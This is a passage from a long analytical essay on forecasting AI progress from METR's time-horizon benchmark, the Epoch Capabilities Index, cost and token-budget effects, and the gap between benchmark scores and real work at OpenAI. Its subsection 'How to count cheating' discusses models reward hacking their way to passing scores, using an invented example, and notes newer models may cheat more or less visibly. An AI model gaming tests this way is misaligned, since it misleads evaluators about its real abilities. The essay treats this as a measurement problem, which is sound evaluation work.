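On the original scale, the best models gained 0.55 units of C a year. The formula converts this linear growth into 7.6-fold growth a year in time horizon. On the current scale, Epoch's rule of thumb at the index's launch was that 5 points corresponded to one doubling.

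The conversion is only approximate for any single model. Marcus notes that Claude Mythos, which topped METR's chart, was not far off trend on the ECI. A change of units can't explain this difference, since a model on trend in one unit should be on trend in the other. Marcus's explanation that Mythos is especially good at coding fits better, because the ECI covers much more than software.

Lewis next compares METR's time horizons with its raw scores, the percentage of tasks each model completes. The time horizon grows exponentially with this score, doubling with about every 6 percentage points. METR's method should produce this pattern. Its tasks run from one second to about 30 hours, a range of nearly 17 doublings, so if they were evenly spread along a logarithmic axis, each doubling would contain about 6% of them. A series of models that completed another 10% of the suite each year would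 double its time horizon about every seven months. The same results can therefore be described as linear progress in the percentage of tasks completed or exponential progress in time horizon.

Lewis grants that this isn't a mere trick of presentation. METR measured human times separately, and it could have turned out that they had nothing to do with which tasks AI models fail. So Lewis looks for an explanation in how people work, and suggests that the time a person needs grows exponentially with how far the task's difficulty exceeds their ability:

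time = k · 2^(difficulty − ability)

Here k is a constant, and one unit of difficulty is the increase that doubles the time a human needs. If the hardest tasks models can manage become one unit harder every seven months, their time horizon doubles every seven months. The time horizon then grows exponentially because human completion time rises exponentially with difficulty, even though the difficulty models can manage rises linearly.

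Some evidence supports treating equal ratios of task time as equal steps in difficulty. Psychologists find that the times people take to answer test questions spread out evenly on a logarithmic axis, and they commonly model a difference in ability as multiplying the time taken. METR's contractors fit that pattern, taking much longer than the maintainers to make the same repairs. But the claim remains a hypothesis, because nobody can measure difficulty separately from how long people take or how often they fail.

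A single model update, from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, raised the time horizon from 293 minutes to 719. If capability is proportional to time horizon, the update added 426 minutes' worth, more than all the progress in the history of computing up to Opus 4.5. Here is the same update on three axes, using Lee's figure of 4 minutes for GPT-4 and Epoch's index values.

| Measure | GPT-4 | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 | Last step as a share of the gain from GPT-4 to Opus 4.5 |
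|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon, minutes | 4 | 293 | 719 | 147% |
| Time horizon, doublings since GPT-4 | 0 | 6.2 | 7.5 | 21% |
| ECI | 126.2 | 150.0 | 155.0 | 21% |

The last two rows match exactly partly by luck, since all these numbers are uncertain, but the match shows how closely the ECI follows the logarithm of time horizon. The update is larger than nearly three years of progress when measured in minutes, but about a fifth of that progress when measured in doublings or index points.

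Lewis admits that Opus 4.6 may be an unfair example, since it was above trend and METR's estimate for it is very uncertain. But the same thing happens with a perfectly regular exponential, which gains as much in each doubling time as its whole previous value. If the doubling time is seven months, the gain over the latest seven months always matches everything before it. Multiplying the time horizon by a constant, or adding a constant to it, doesn't change this, because the gains keep the same proportions.

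Someone could accept the conclusion and say that people's intuitions about ability are logarithmic, like their hearing of loudness. Lewis replies that exponential units would then have to apply to people too. A five-year-old and a mathematics PhD would be many orders of magnitude apart, and an AI a hundred times better than the average person could still be far below the best person. One commenter on the essay objects that steady gains in Elo or ECI are exponential improvement in other units. For Elo this is right if improvement means the odds of winning. So the test case makes it hard to hold that capability is proportional to time horizon, but it doesn't establish that capability is linear.

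### A possible flaw shared by both measures

The ECI and the time horizon both began to rise faster in 2024. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* calls the two results consistent and notes that they roughly coincide with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Lewis suggests the measures may instead share a flaw, because both combine older, easier tests with newer, harder ones that separate models more sharply.

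The join in METR's suite is where the single-step tasks end and the longer HCAST tasks begin. If an HCAST task is like a chain of single steps that must all succeed, small improvements in per-step reliability compound. A model that improves from 95% to 98% on each step gains 3 points on a one-step task, but its success rate on a 20-step task rises from 36% to 67%. Steady progress would then appear to speed up once the longer tasks began to determine the score. Lewis finds that the trend in raw scores does bend at about 25%, close to the join. The odd result for Opus 4.6 is also consistent with this explanation, since a single curve must fit two sets of tasks with different slopes.

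The ECI gives each benchmark its own slope, which should correct for this if the formula is right. But most of the benchmarks added around 2024 test mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which reasoning models are good at. That could have weighted the whole index towards those skills. Lewis calculates that benchmarks from 2024 onwards have slopes on average about 1.5 times as steep as earlier ones, or about twice as steep without a statistical penalty that holds the slopes down.

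Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found a speed-up in the ECI, in METR's time horizon and in an index of mathematics benchmarks, but none in WeirdML, which is a single benchmark and so has no joins between benchmarks. *WeirdML Time Horizons* likewise fits one curve to the whole period from June 2023 to February 2026, with a doubling time of about five months, though a language model estimated the human times. Epoch offers a different explanation for WeirdML's result, which is that the benchmark allows only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that AI companies haven't focused on in training, and that its data cover only about a year before reasoning models.

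Lewis calls the case far from conclusive. Older benchmarks might have shallow slopes because most recent models score near their ceilings. Lewis hasn't tested the hypothesis by refitting the index on only the earlier or only the later benchmarks, and with so little data, a real speed-up might also disappear in the refit. The hypothesis is a good reason not to treat the ECI and the time horizon as independent evidence of a speed-up, but a much weaker reason to think there wasn't one, since reasoning models did arrive at that time and Epoch's explanation for WeirdML is plausible.

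### Labour and money

Lewis thinks it helps only a little to reply that employers pay for work by the hour, so a doubled time horizon may mean doubled usefulness, whatever has happened to intelligence. Employers also pay for many short jobs, which don't lengthen a time horizon. The evidence from programmers also links time horizon to usefulness only loosely. While the best time horizon rose from about one hour to about five, METR's studies of AI's effect on programmers' speed went from finding a slowdown of about 20% to finding, with many caveats, a speed-up of about 20%.

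Money is on a ratio scale, and Lewis considers economic measures the least bad summary of AI progress. The amount customers will pay for a better model shows how much the improvement is worth to them, though not how much more capable the model is. It is also more obvious why people should care about unemployment doubling than about an ECI of 300.

These measures also have problems. AI companies' revenue and investment are growing roughly exponentially, while effects on employment are hard to detect. Revenue can reflect subsidized prices, and it lags behind what the models can do. Revenue is also no safer to extrapolate. A commenter on Lewis's essay remarks that if Anthropic's revenue trend continued, the company would earn as much as the rest of the world economy in about three years.

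### Keeping the claim to the measure

Some conclusions don't depend on the units. If one model has a longer time horizon than another, it also ranks higher on the logarithm of the time horizon. Lee says Opus 4.6 is clearly better than earlier models but that it's hard to say how much better, and this claim is safe because it only ranks the models. Lewis allows slightly more, because people can often tell which of two gaps is larger. For example, the United States is further from North Korea than from Iceland in how democratic it is, even though nobody can say how many times further.

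Dates don't depend on the units either. A trend reaches 167 hours on the same date whether the axis shows hours or their logarithm. The choice of axis does affect which curve looks straight, and so which line a forecaster is tempted to extend, but we can still check the forecast against what happens. For example, we can check METR's forecast of a one-month time horizon without agreeing on what capability is.

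Lewis accepts this defence but finds it "a bit too convenient". Forecasters choose a threshold such as one month because they think something important happens at that point, and that belief needs evidence that the trend doesn't provide.

The practical rule is to name the measure and either limit the claim to it or argue separately for anything further. METR's data are enough to support the claim "The 50% time horizon on METR's software tasks has doubled about every seven months." The claim "AI has become twice as capable every seven months" also requires a reason to think that capability is proportional to time horizon, and the Opus example counts against that. Concluding that AI will soon do a programmer's job requires evidence from programmers' jobs, such as the records of real work at OpenAI and Google that Naam uses. For the danger from AI-assisted hacking, Lewis suggests looking at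 security incidents, newly discovered software flaws and insurance prices.

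## Choosing the horizontal axis and what to hold fixed

METR's chart has calendar dates along the bottom. AI models improve over time because companies spend more on computing power and researchers find better methods, and a chart could show progress against either of these instead.

David Rein, one of the METR researchers behind the chart, at first doubted that calendar time would work as the horizontal axis. In AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, a podcast interview recorded in September 2025, Rein recalls expecting no regular trend, because progress would depend on arbitrary events such as which company got a deal for chips. The straight line changed Rein's mind. Rein now sees the trend as something like an economic model in which competing firms invest more and more resources, and suggests that exponential growth in money and computing power may be causing the trend.

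### The same growth on two axes

Suppose the time horizon y depends on an input x, such as training compute (the number of calculations used to train a model), through a power law:

y = a · x^p

Here a and p are constants. If p is one half, for example, a model needs four times the compute to double its time horizon. Now let the input grow exponentially, with a doubling time of Dₓ, so that x = X₀ · 2^(t/Dₓ). Substituting this gives

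y = a · X₀^p · 2^(p·t/Dₓ)

This is an exponential in time with a doubling time of Dₓ/p. The same data therefore follow an exponential when plotted against time and a power law when plotted against compute. A score that gains a fixed number of points per doubling of the time horizon, as the ECI roughly does, rises linearly with time and logarithmically with compute.

Suppose compute doubles every 6 months and the time horizon doubles every 7, so p is 6/7. After 42 months, compute has doubled seven times and grown 128-fold, while the time horizon has doubled six times and grown 64-fold. An index that gains 5 points each time the horizon doubles has risen by 30, and each further point takes about 18% more compute than the last. The same progress is therefore exponential when the horizon is plotted against time, steady when the index is plotted against time, and a case of diminishing returns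 when the index is plotted against compute.

The choice of axis affects the forecast when the input's growth rate changes. If compute growth slows to one doubling every 12 months and the power law holds, the trend against compute will continue, but the time horizon will double every 14 months instead of every 7.

Any two quantities that grow exponentially over the same period follow a power law when plotted against each other, so a good fit between the time horizon and compute doesn't show that compute is the cause. The time horizon would also follow a power law when plotted against AI companies' revenue. Separating the causes requires data from periods or companies in which the inputs grew at different rates.

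### What each input leaves out

Training compute is a natural axis for asking what a larger training run would achieve, but it doesn't capture improvements in training methods. METR (2026) studied the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible. By some measures, methods in the contest have become 700 times as efficient since GPT-2. On a chart that plots models from different years against raw compute, gains like these look like the effect of more compute.

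Total spending includes researchers' wages and the cost of experiments, so it suits an investor who wants to know what the next advance will cost. Spending grows more slowly than compute when computing gets cheaper.

Research effort is harder to count. From interviews with two prolific NanoGPT contestants, METR estimated that a 1% speed-up takes about 16 hours of skilled work, and the effort per improvement seems to have stayed fairly stable. At that rate, each halving of training time takes roughly 1,100 hours of work. The decline is exponential in hours worked, but it is exponential in calendar time only if people work the same number of hours each month.

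AI agents now do part of this work, so counting staff or their hours misses some of it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) puts the median OpenAI researcher's use of agents in October 2026 at $2,400 a day at list prices, 62% more than in September.

A forecast along one of these axes gives a date only when combined with a forecast of how fast the input will grow. A trend in calendar time already combines the two, which is convenient as long as the input keeps growing at its old rate.

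### Which date and which models

A model can be dated by when its developer finished training it, when staff started using it, or when the public got it. METR uses the date of the public announcement. If the gap between training and release is constant, the choice of date shifts the trend line sideways without changing its slope, but a changing gap changes the slope too. Suppose a company finishes training two models 24 months apart, and releases the first after six months and the second after two. The releases are then only 20 months apart, so a time horizon that doubles every 7 months by training date appears to double every 5.8 months by release date. If companies instead begin to hold models back for longer, release dates make progress look slower than it is.

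Release dates are the right ones to plot for predicting what customers will be able to use. The date of first internal use is better for predicting when AI will speed up a developer's own research, but outsiders seldom know it. Even in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The choice of date matters because, as Zvi points out, the public models alone are consistent with a single jump at Claude Mythos and no lasting change of pace, but Anthropic's unreleased models rule that out.

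When capability is plotted by release date, the record rises at each launch and stays flat in between. A forecaster who measures growth from just before one launch to just after a later one will overestimate the rate.

According to Rein, METR fits its trend only to the best model at each date and leaves out weaker ones, such as those built for speed. This is suitable for tracking what is possible, but it favours overestimates, because a model whose ability is overestimated is more likely to set a record. If the errors grow over time, as they may have near the top of METR's range, this selection makes the fitted trend steeper.

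Fitting the trend to all models instead shows what a typical release can do. That trend would flatten if companies began to release more small, cheap models, even if the best models kept improving at the same rate. A series from one developer avoids differences between companies and helps show whether that developer is speeding up, but it has fewer points. Any of these series may have gaps. In mid-2026, METR had no time horizons for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5, and warned readers not to treat its results as a complete record of the most capable models.

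### Test conditions

An AI agent usually does better when it can use more tokens, so its ability is a curve that rises with spending. METR (2026) reviews the ways to turn that curve into a single number. Testers can give every model the same budget, or raise the budget until the score levels off, as Kwa and colleagues aimed to do. They can also fix the score and report the cost of reaching it, but this method gives no figure for a task the model can't do at any price, so it misses newly possible tasks.

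*More compute, more capability*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, measured how much the token budget affects results on short cybersecurity tasks. Raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task lengthened the best models' 80% time horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14 and made the trend over the past year about 60% steeper. The Decoder reports doubling times of 67 to 91 days at the lower limit and 40 to 50 days at the higher one.

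A token limit changes the slope because it holds back newer models the most. These models can otherwise do longer tasks, which a low limit cuts off first because they need more tokens. AISI found that the number of tokens an agent needs for a task rises almost in proportion to the time a person needs. It estimates that a one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions and a week's work billions.

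The choice of budget can change a forecast substantially. If both trends continued from their current values, the low-budget trend would reach METR's one-month threshold of 167 hours in about 17 months and the high-budget trend in about 5. AISI had kept the low limit because without it the models succeeded too often for AISI to calculate a time horizon. The limit made the models comparable with one another but understated what they could do.

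Two models with the same token budget can also differ in cost. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) compares two models that both scored about 27% on FrontierMath. In April 2025, o4-mini needed 43 million tokens, while in December GPT-5.2 needed only 5 million. Token use fell by a factor of nearly nine, but the cost fell only by a factor of about three, because each GPT-5.2 token cost more.

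The software around the model, called the scaffold, also affects results. AISI runs every model in the same simple scaffold, which keeps conditions equal but may suit some models better than others. METR fits the scaffold to the model, sometimes using a company's own coding tool such as Claude Code or Codex. For a fair comparison, testers then need to put similar effort into every model. If they worked harder to get good results from newer models, the trend would partly reflect that extra work. METR changed its evaluation software in January 2026 and found that the change had a relatively small effect.

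### Whether the cost of longer tasks is rising too

METR's method avoids cutting models off early, but it lets spending per task rise from one model to the next. In December 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord, in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, asked whether the trend was therefore becoming "the Formula 1 of AI performance", showing what is possible but not what is practical. Ord notes that over seven years models had grown about 4,000-fold in size and the number of tokens they generate per task about 100,000-fold. Large efficiency gains offset some of the added cost.

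Ord measures hourly cost, which is the cost of running a model on a task as long as the model's time horizon, divided by that horizon in human hours. If the horizon and the cost both triple each year, the hourly cost stays the same, but if the cost grows faster than the horizon, AI becomes more expensive relative to people.

Ord derived hourly costs from a METR chart that shows how several models' time horizons lengthen with spending. METR couldn't supply the costs directly because it often keeps spending long after a model has stopped improving. On the chart, human work cost $120 an hour, while the models' lowest rates ranged from $0.40 an hour for Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to $40 for o3.

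The hourly rates were much higher near the limit of what each model could do. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, so a task less than three times as long cost about 25 times as much. At its full horizon of an hour and a half, where it would fail half the time, o3 cost $350 an hour, or $525 for a task a person would do for $180.

Models with longer time horizons tended to have higher hourly costs. Ord considers this moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially and that practical use will fall further and further behind METR's trend. But the sample was small, Ord plotted costs against time horizon rather than release date, and METR's prices for OpenAI's models may have been several times too high.

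Rein had been more optimistic about the cost of agents that September. METR was then limiting agents to about 8 million tokens, which Rein thought made them at least ten times cheaper than skilled people on the longer tasks. Rein didn't have exact costs to hand, though, and expected very long tasks to become expensive.

In *Expenditure on Agents* (2026), Tom Cunningham, also of METR, argues that agents can generally either do a task more cheaply than people or not do it at all. If so, there are few tasks that AI can do but that are too expensive to give it, and METR's trend can't run far ahead of practical use. METR's test of agents on NanoGPT fits this. After spending more than $10,000, METR estimated that people became better value than agents at budgets somewhere between zero and $3,000, depending on the model. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress however much was spent on them.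 AISI's results are a reason for caution, since the newest models were still improving at budgets where older ones had stopped.

Epoch AI gives a different reply, noting that all the models Ord compared were among the best when they came out. Once a model reaches a given level of capability, the cost of reaching it falls by a factor of very roughly 5 to 10 each year. A job that costs $50,000 when AI can first do it might cost $500 two years later. Epoch AI cautions that the cost may fall more slowly outside benchmarks, because small models trained to imitate larger ones tend to do best on benchmarks.

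Ord and Epoch AI can both be right, because the newest abilities can become more expensive at launch while older ones get cheaper. If AI first does a task at k times the human price, and that cost falls by a factor of g each year, AI matches the human price after

wait in years = log k / log g

For o3, k was about 2.9, so Epoch AI's rates give a wait of six to eight months, ignoring the cost of failures. If k stays constant, the trend for affordable AI is METR's trend shifted later by that wait. If every year k doubled and costs fell fivefold, the wait would grow by about five months each year, and a seven-month doubling time would become ten months for affordable AI. Ord's concern therefore matters most if k is rising, and a plot of hourly cost against release date could show whether it is.

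The right axis depends on what the forecaster wants to know.

| Question | Horizontal axis | What to hold fixed |
|---|---|---|
| When will customers have a model this capable? | Public release date | Test conditions, and a rule for which models count |
| When will a developer have one for its own research? | Date of first internal use | The developer, with unreleased models included |
| How large a training budget will it take? | Training compute or total spending | Training methods, or a stated allowance for better ones |
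| How much research will it take? | Hours of work, including work by agents | The problem and the standard of success |
| What can a model do at a given price per task? | Money spent per task | The model and its software |
| When will AI do a task for less than a person? | Calendar time, with cost per task on the vertical axis | The task and the required success rate |

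## Stating the current position

A forecast counts doublings from a present value, Y₀. "AI can now do a week's work" is too vague to serve as Y₀. A usable value specifies the model and its release date, the set of tasks, the success rate, the uncertainty interval and whose working hours it counts.

The newest values come from TH2, the suite METR published on 20 November 2026. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report by The Information that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a 40-hour work week. Faisal gives neither a success rate nor an interval. METR's headline figures are for 50% success, so the 40-hour figure is probably a 50% horizon.

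In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam reports a similar estimate by Benjamin Todd, the founder of the organisation 80,000 Hours, who converted Anthropic's internal capability index into task lengths and got 30 to 40 hours for the most powerful available models. For 80% success, the last value Naam takes from METR's chart is 4 hours, for Claude Mythos in early 2026. Naam also converts ECI scores into 80% horizons, and the published ratios imply about 9 hours for OpenAI's models in autumn. That is between a fifth and a quarter of 40 hours, the usual ratio between horizons at the two success rates, but it is converted from ECI scores rather than measured directly.

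The value also applies to a particular date. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026), OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 18 November, two days before METR's report. At the 3.6-month doubling time that Faisal gives, a September value is about 0.8 doublings out of date by early December. A forecaster should count doublings from September or use a newer model's value.

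### What saturation does to the interval

To locate a model's horizon, METR needs tasks the model can do and tasks it can't. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in TH1.1, which made it hard to put an upper bound on its ability, as Lee explains. When a model rarely fails, a curve that crosses 50% just beyond the longest tasks fits the results about as well as one that crosses far beyond them.

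AIgazine's *Claude Opus 4.6 sets new AI task time horizon record* reported METR's first estimate of Opus 4.6's 50% horizon as about 14.5 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 6 hours to nearly 98. On 3 March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its regularization, a penalty in the fitting procedure that discourages steep curves, and the estimate fell to 12 hours. The forum commenter tdko noted that the correction lowered some recent 50% horizons by 10 to 20% and slightly raised the 80% horizons. A steeper curve would produce both changes, since it brings the two horizons closer together.

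Cotra gives the corrected interval as 5.3 to 66 hours. It extends 2.5 doublings above the estimate but only 1.2 below, because METR had too few long tasks to rule out a much longer horizon.

Marcus calls the worry about a "broken" graph a red herring, because the suite ran out of hard tasks only at 50% success and still had plenty at 80%. That's fair for Mythos, whose 80% horizon of 4 hours was well within the suite's range. But METR reads both horizons off one curve, so an error in the slope affects the 80% value too. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, the longest METR had measured up to then, but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes, about the same as older models. Its 50% horizon was therefore nearly 11 times its 80% horizon, while the usual ratio is four to six.

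Nguyen and Fithian give a reason to distrust 80% values of that size. They replaced METR's straight-line relation between difficulty and the logarithm of human time with a flexible curve, and the resulting horizons predicted the models' results better. Because difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes, going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Within that range, a small change in a model's success rate can therefore change its horizon a lot.

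The essay *You're gonna need a bigger boat* argues that METR's intervals are too wide to separate models with obvious differences in ability, which hides any change of trend over a short period. Overlapping intervals are less of a problem for ranking two models than they appear, because an unusually easy set of tasks raises both models' estimates. They are a real problem for Y₀, where a forecaster compares one model with a fixed threshold and the error from the task set doesn't cancel.

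METR excluded models with a 50% horizon above 16 hours from the TH1.1 trend. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a study of the economics of software, follows the same rule when projecting when agents will reach a workweek or a work-year. Because the rule leaves the best models out of the fit, a current value taken from the end of the line is already an extrapolation. TH2's longer tasks should help with the upper bound, though Faisal reports that most of the suite's human completion times are estimates.

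### How to count cheating

Reviewers who catch a model reward hacking have to decide how to count the run, and the choice matters most for models near the top of a suite.

Suppose a new invented model makes six attempts at each of six tasks, which take a person 1, 4, 16, 64, 256 and 1,024 minutes. It solves the three shortest every time, the 64-minute task five times and the 256-minute task four times. On the 1,024-minute task it succeeds once, fails twice and cheats its way to a passing score three times. METR's curve then gives

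| Treatment of the three runs | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 5.7 hours |
| Leave them out | 7.8 hours |
| Count them as successes | 25 hours |

Scoring three of the 36 runs differently moves the horizon by 2.1 doublings, because those three are half of the evidence about the longest task. Counting them as failures may be too harsh, since a model that took a shortcut might have completed the task without it. Leaving them out assumes that the model would have done as well on those runs as on the others. Counting them as successes credits the model with work it didn't do.

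METR's values also depend on how many cheating runs its reviewers catch. If newer models cheat more often, or less visibly, the error grows over time and affects the slope of the trend as well as its current value.

### Turning the errors into doublings

The table converts the main uncertainties into doublings, including several from earlier in the discussion of METR's method.

| Source of uncertainty | Factor | Doublings | What to do about it |
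|---|---|---|---|
| Sample of tasks (interval for Opus 4.6) | 2.3 down, 5.5 up | −1.2 to +2.5 | Include in the range |
| Human times wrong by a typical difference between two people | 2.3 either way | ±1.2 | Include in the range |
| Change of suite from TH1 to TH1.1 (GPT-5) | 1.6 | 0.6 | Mostly in the range already |
| 80% success instead of 50% | 4 to 6 | 2.0 to 2.6 | State the success rate |
| Time of a project's maintainers instead of contractors | 5 to 18 | 2.3 to 4.2 | State whose time it is |
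| Rule for cheating (invented model) | 4.4 | 2.1 | State the rule |
| September value used in December | 1.7 | 0.8 | State the release date |

A wider range can't make up for an unstated success rate, because a 50% horizon and an 80% horizon are both correct but measure different things, and their average measures neither. The range doesn't need to be widened for the change of task suite, because METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that the new estimates for the 14 re-tested models generally lay within the old confidence intervals.

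Independent errors partly cancel, so they combine as the square root of the sum of their squares. Two errors of 1.2 doublings combine to 1.7, not 2.4. If TH2's sampling error is as large as the one for Opus 4.6, the range around 40 hours extends 1.7 doublings down and 2.8 up. Y₀ could then be stated as a 50% horizon of about 40 hours, and perhaps anything from 12 to 270, for GPT-6 Astra (released in September 2026) on METR's tasks. These hours measure how long the tasks take skilled people new to the project. The upper end is probably too high, because TH2 has longer tasks.

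### Success on real work at OpenAI

The hours in that statement still come from benchmark tasks. In November 2026 OpenAI published estimates of how often agents complete research tasks from its staff without human help. Between March and October the rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI acknowledged that its models do worse on this work than on the easier, more verifiable tasks in METR's original suite.

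The rates behind the averages differ widely. OpenAI's summary gives the first, third and fifth rates below, and the Russian-language report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) gives the others.

| Kind of work | Done without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
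| Building environments to train and test models | 29% |
| Writing code for the systems that run finished models | 25% |

TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* lists rates for broader categories between August and October: 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for research infrastructure. A forecast about automating research has to account for the low rates as well as the average, because a project that needs all of these kinds of work can stall on the one that agents do worst.

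OpenAI warns that part of the improvement may come from changes in which tasks researchers give to agents. The direction of this bias is unclear. The success rate rises if researchers learn what agents do well and choose suitable tasks, but falls if they become more ambitious and choose harder ones.

Two success rates are just enough to fit METR's curve and estimate a rough time horizon. This estimate assumes that the tasks in each band are as long as its geometric midpoint, 2.83 hours for the shorter band and 5.66 hours for the longer one. In October, the log-odds of success, ln(p/(1 − p)), were −0.16 in the shorter band and −0.62 in the longer one. The drop over one doubling of length gives a β of 0.46. The curve therefore reaches 50% at 0.16/0.46 = 0.35 doublings below 2.83 hours, or 2 hours 13 minutes. The same steps for March give a β of 0.69 and a 50% horizon of 51 minutes.

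On this rough calculation, the 50% horizon for OpenAI's own work doubled 1.4 times in seven months, or once every five months. The 80% horizon, which is further from the data, rose only from 13 minutes to 16.

### Naam's comparison

Naam's gaps of 41-fold for Google and 33-fold for OpenAI are based on 80% horizons for real work of around 9 and 16 minutes, respectively. On the same comparison, the original AI 2027 scenario, which forecast very rapid progress using METR-style task lengths, overestimates real-work horizons by a factor of more than 100.

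For the OpenAI figure, Naam raised the success rates to allow for failures that weren't the model's fault, such as those caused by ambiguous tasks, unsolvable tasks or broken tools. Naam says the size of the adjustment doesn't change the conclusions much.

Impossible tasks could change the 80% figure a good deal. If 10% of tasks are impossible for anyone, an agent must succeed on 89% of the possible ones to succeed on 80% overall. On a curve as flat as OpenAI's in October, that shortens the 80% horizon by 1.5 doublings, to about a third of its length, but shortens the 50% horizon by only half a doubling. Both of Naam's real-work values fall between 2 and 30 minutes. If task length in that range affects success on OpenAI's tasks as little as Nguyen and Fithian found for METR's, small errors in the success rate would change those values considerably.

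The two sides also time tasks differently. METR's hours come mostly from people new to a project. Naam accepts that an expert in the field might be up to ten times faster, but replies that the gaps are larger than that. They are, but a tenfold correction would shrink a 33-fold gap to 3.3-fold and a 41-fold gap to 4.1-fold. An 18-fold correction, the top of METR's range for its own maintainers, would almost eliminate the OpenAI gap. So unfamiliarity could account for most of the gap in level if OpenAI estimated its task lengths from the speed of its own researchers.

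Other evidence supports Naam's view that benchmark scores overstate performance at work. Epoch AI gave tasks from its own staff's work to six models, including the two with the highest ECI scores of any model, GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Fable 5.2. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six met Epoch's standard for an employee.

### Whether the gap is growing

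A constant gap only delays a forecast, as Naam grants, but a widening one means that real work is improving more slowly than the benchmark. Let D_b be the doubling time on the benchmark and D_r the doubling time on real work, both in months. The gap, measured in doublings, then widens each month by

1/D_b − 1/D_r

If capability doubles every 3.6 months on the benchmark and every 5 months on real work, the gap widens by 0.9 doublings a year, and the delay between reaching a threshold on the benchmark and reaching it on real work is longer for more distant thresholds.

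OpenAI's data allow a rough test. The first column below uses the best benchmark values from early 2026, and the second uses the autumn values.

| | Early 2026 | Autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark, 50% success | 12 hours (Opus 4.6) | about 40 hours (GPT-6 Astra) |
| OpenAI's work, 50% success | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Ratio | 14 | 18 |
| Benchmark, 80% success | 4 hours (Mythos) | about 9 hours (from ECI scores) |
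| OpenAI's work, 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |
| Ratio | 19 | 33 |

At 50% success, the gap hardly changed. The interval for Opus 4.6 alone is far wider than the difference between 14 and 18. Small errors in OpenAI's rates also matter. If agents had completed 50% of the two-to-four-hour tasks in October instead of 46%, their horizon would have doubled every four months instead of every five.

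At 80% success the gap did widen, which agrees with Naam. The horizon for OpenAI's work grew at a rate equivalent to doubling every 19 months, because most of the improvement came on long tasks and the curve became flatter. This may be because agents increasingly fail for reasons unrelated to length, such as unclear instructions or broken tools, or because researchers changed which tasks they hand over. The 80% values are much less certain than the 50% ones because they depend on extending a curve to tasks far shorter than two hours.

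According to Faisal, Naam found that the gap has roughly tripled since June, but the wording doesn't make clear whether he means the gap with METR's chart or with AI 2027. If he means METR's chart, tripling by October would be faster than steady trends allow. OpenAI gained 16.4 points a year on its internal version of the ECI, according to the Russian report, and Naam counts every five points as one doubling. That makes 1.1 doublings in four months, which would roughly double the gap if real work didn't improve at all. Tripling it would require a jump, and GPT-6 Astra did come out during that period. Google has published figures for only one period, so we can't tell from them whether its gap is growing.

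The data therefore support treating the gap as mainly a delay for claims about 50% success. An 18-fold gap is 4.2 doublings, or 15 months at the chart's recent rate. OpenAI's figures don't support applying the benchmark's growth rate to claims about work that must be reliable, such as agents running research without supervision.

### Work that people have to judge

Automatic tests miss faults that a colleague would notice. METR found that agents do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole. Consistent with this, *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) reports that maintainers rejected half of the AI-written code changes that had passed the tests of SWE-bench, a benchmark built from real software repairs, because of poor code quality or broken conventions. Maintainers also reject changes written by people, so the fair comparison is with their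 rejection rate for human work.

A loss of this kind can't always be expressed as a number of doublings. If maintainers rejected half of the passing changes at every task length, even a model that passed every test would produce acceptable work only half the time. A model's success rate would be below 50% on any task where it sometimes failed the tests, so the 50% horizon for acceptable work would not be useful. A forecaster would need to know how rejection varies with task length, or use a horizon defined at a lower success rate.

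Models did poorly on TH2's judgment tasks. They designed AI evaluations, but METR's staff considered none of them useful, Newsroom America reports. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed the more creative tests and wasn't surprised by the results.

The newest models are nonetheless better at designing evaluations. METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", while a year earlier it had rated models "clearly below the bar". These grades only rank the models, so nobody can use them to calculate a doubling time or to say how many further steps Opus 5.5 is from producing a design that METR would use. Faisal notes that the suite has few such tasks, and Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-verify work to remain difficult to establish. The current position on this kind of work can therefore be reported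 only as a dated grade, which can't supply Y₀, the starting value in the formula for a crossing date.

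## Estimating the doubling time and detecting a change in it

METR's published estimates of the doubling time of its trend range from under three months to about seven. Part of the difference comes from newer models, and the rest comes from choices about which models to include in the fit and which tasks to test them on.

### Fitting the line

To estimate a doubling time, METR plots the logarithm of each model's time horizon against its release date and fits a straight line. Let t be a model's release date and z the base-2 logarithm of its horizon, and let t̄ and z̄ be their averages. The line that minimizes the sum of the squared vertical gaps has the slope

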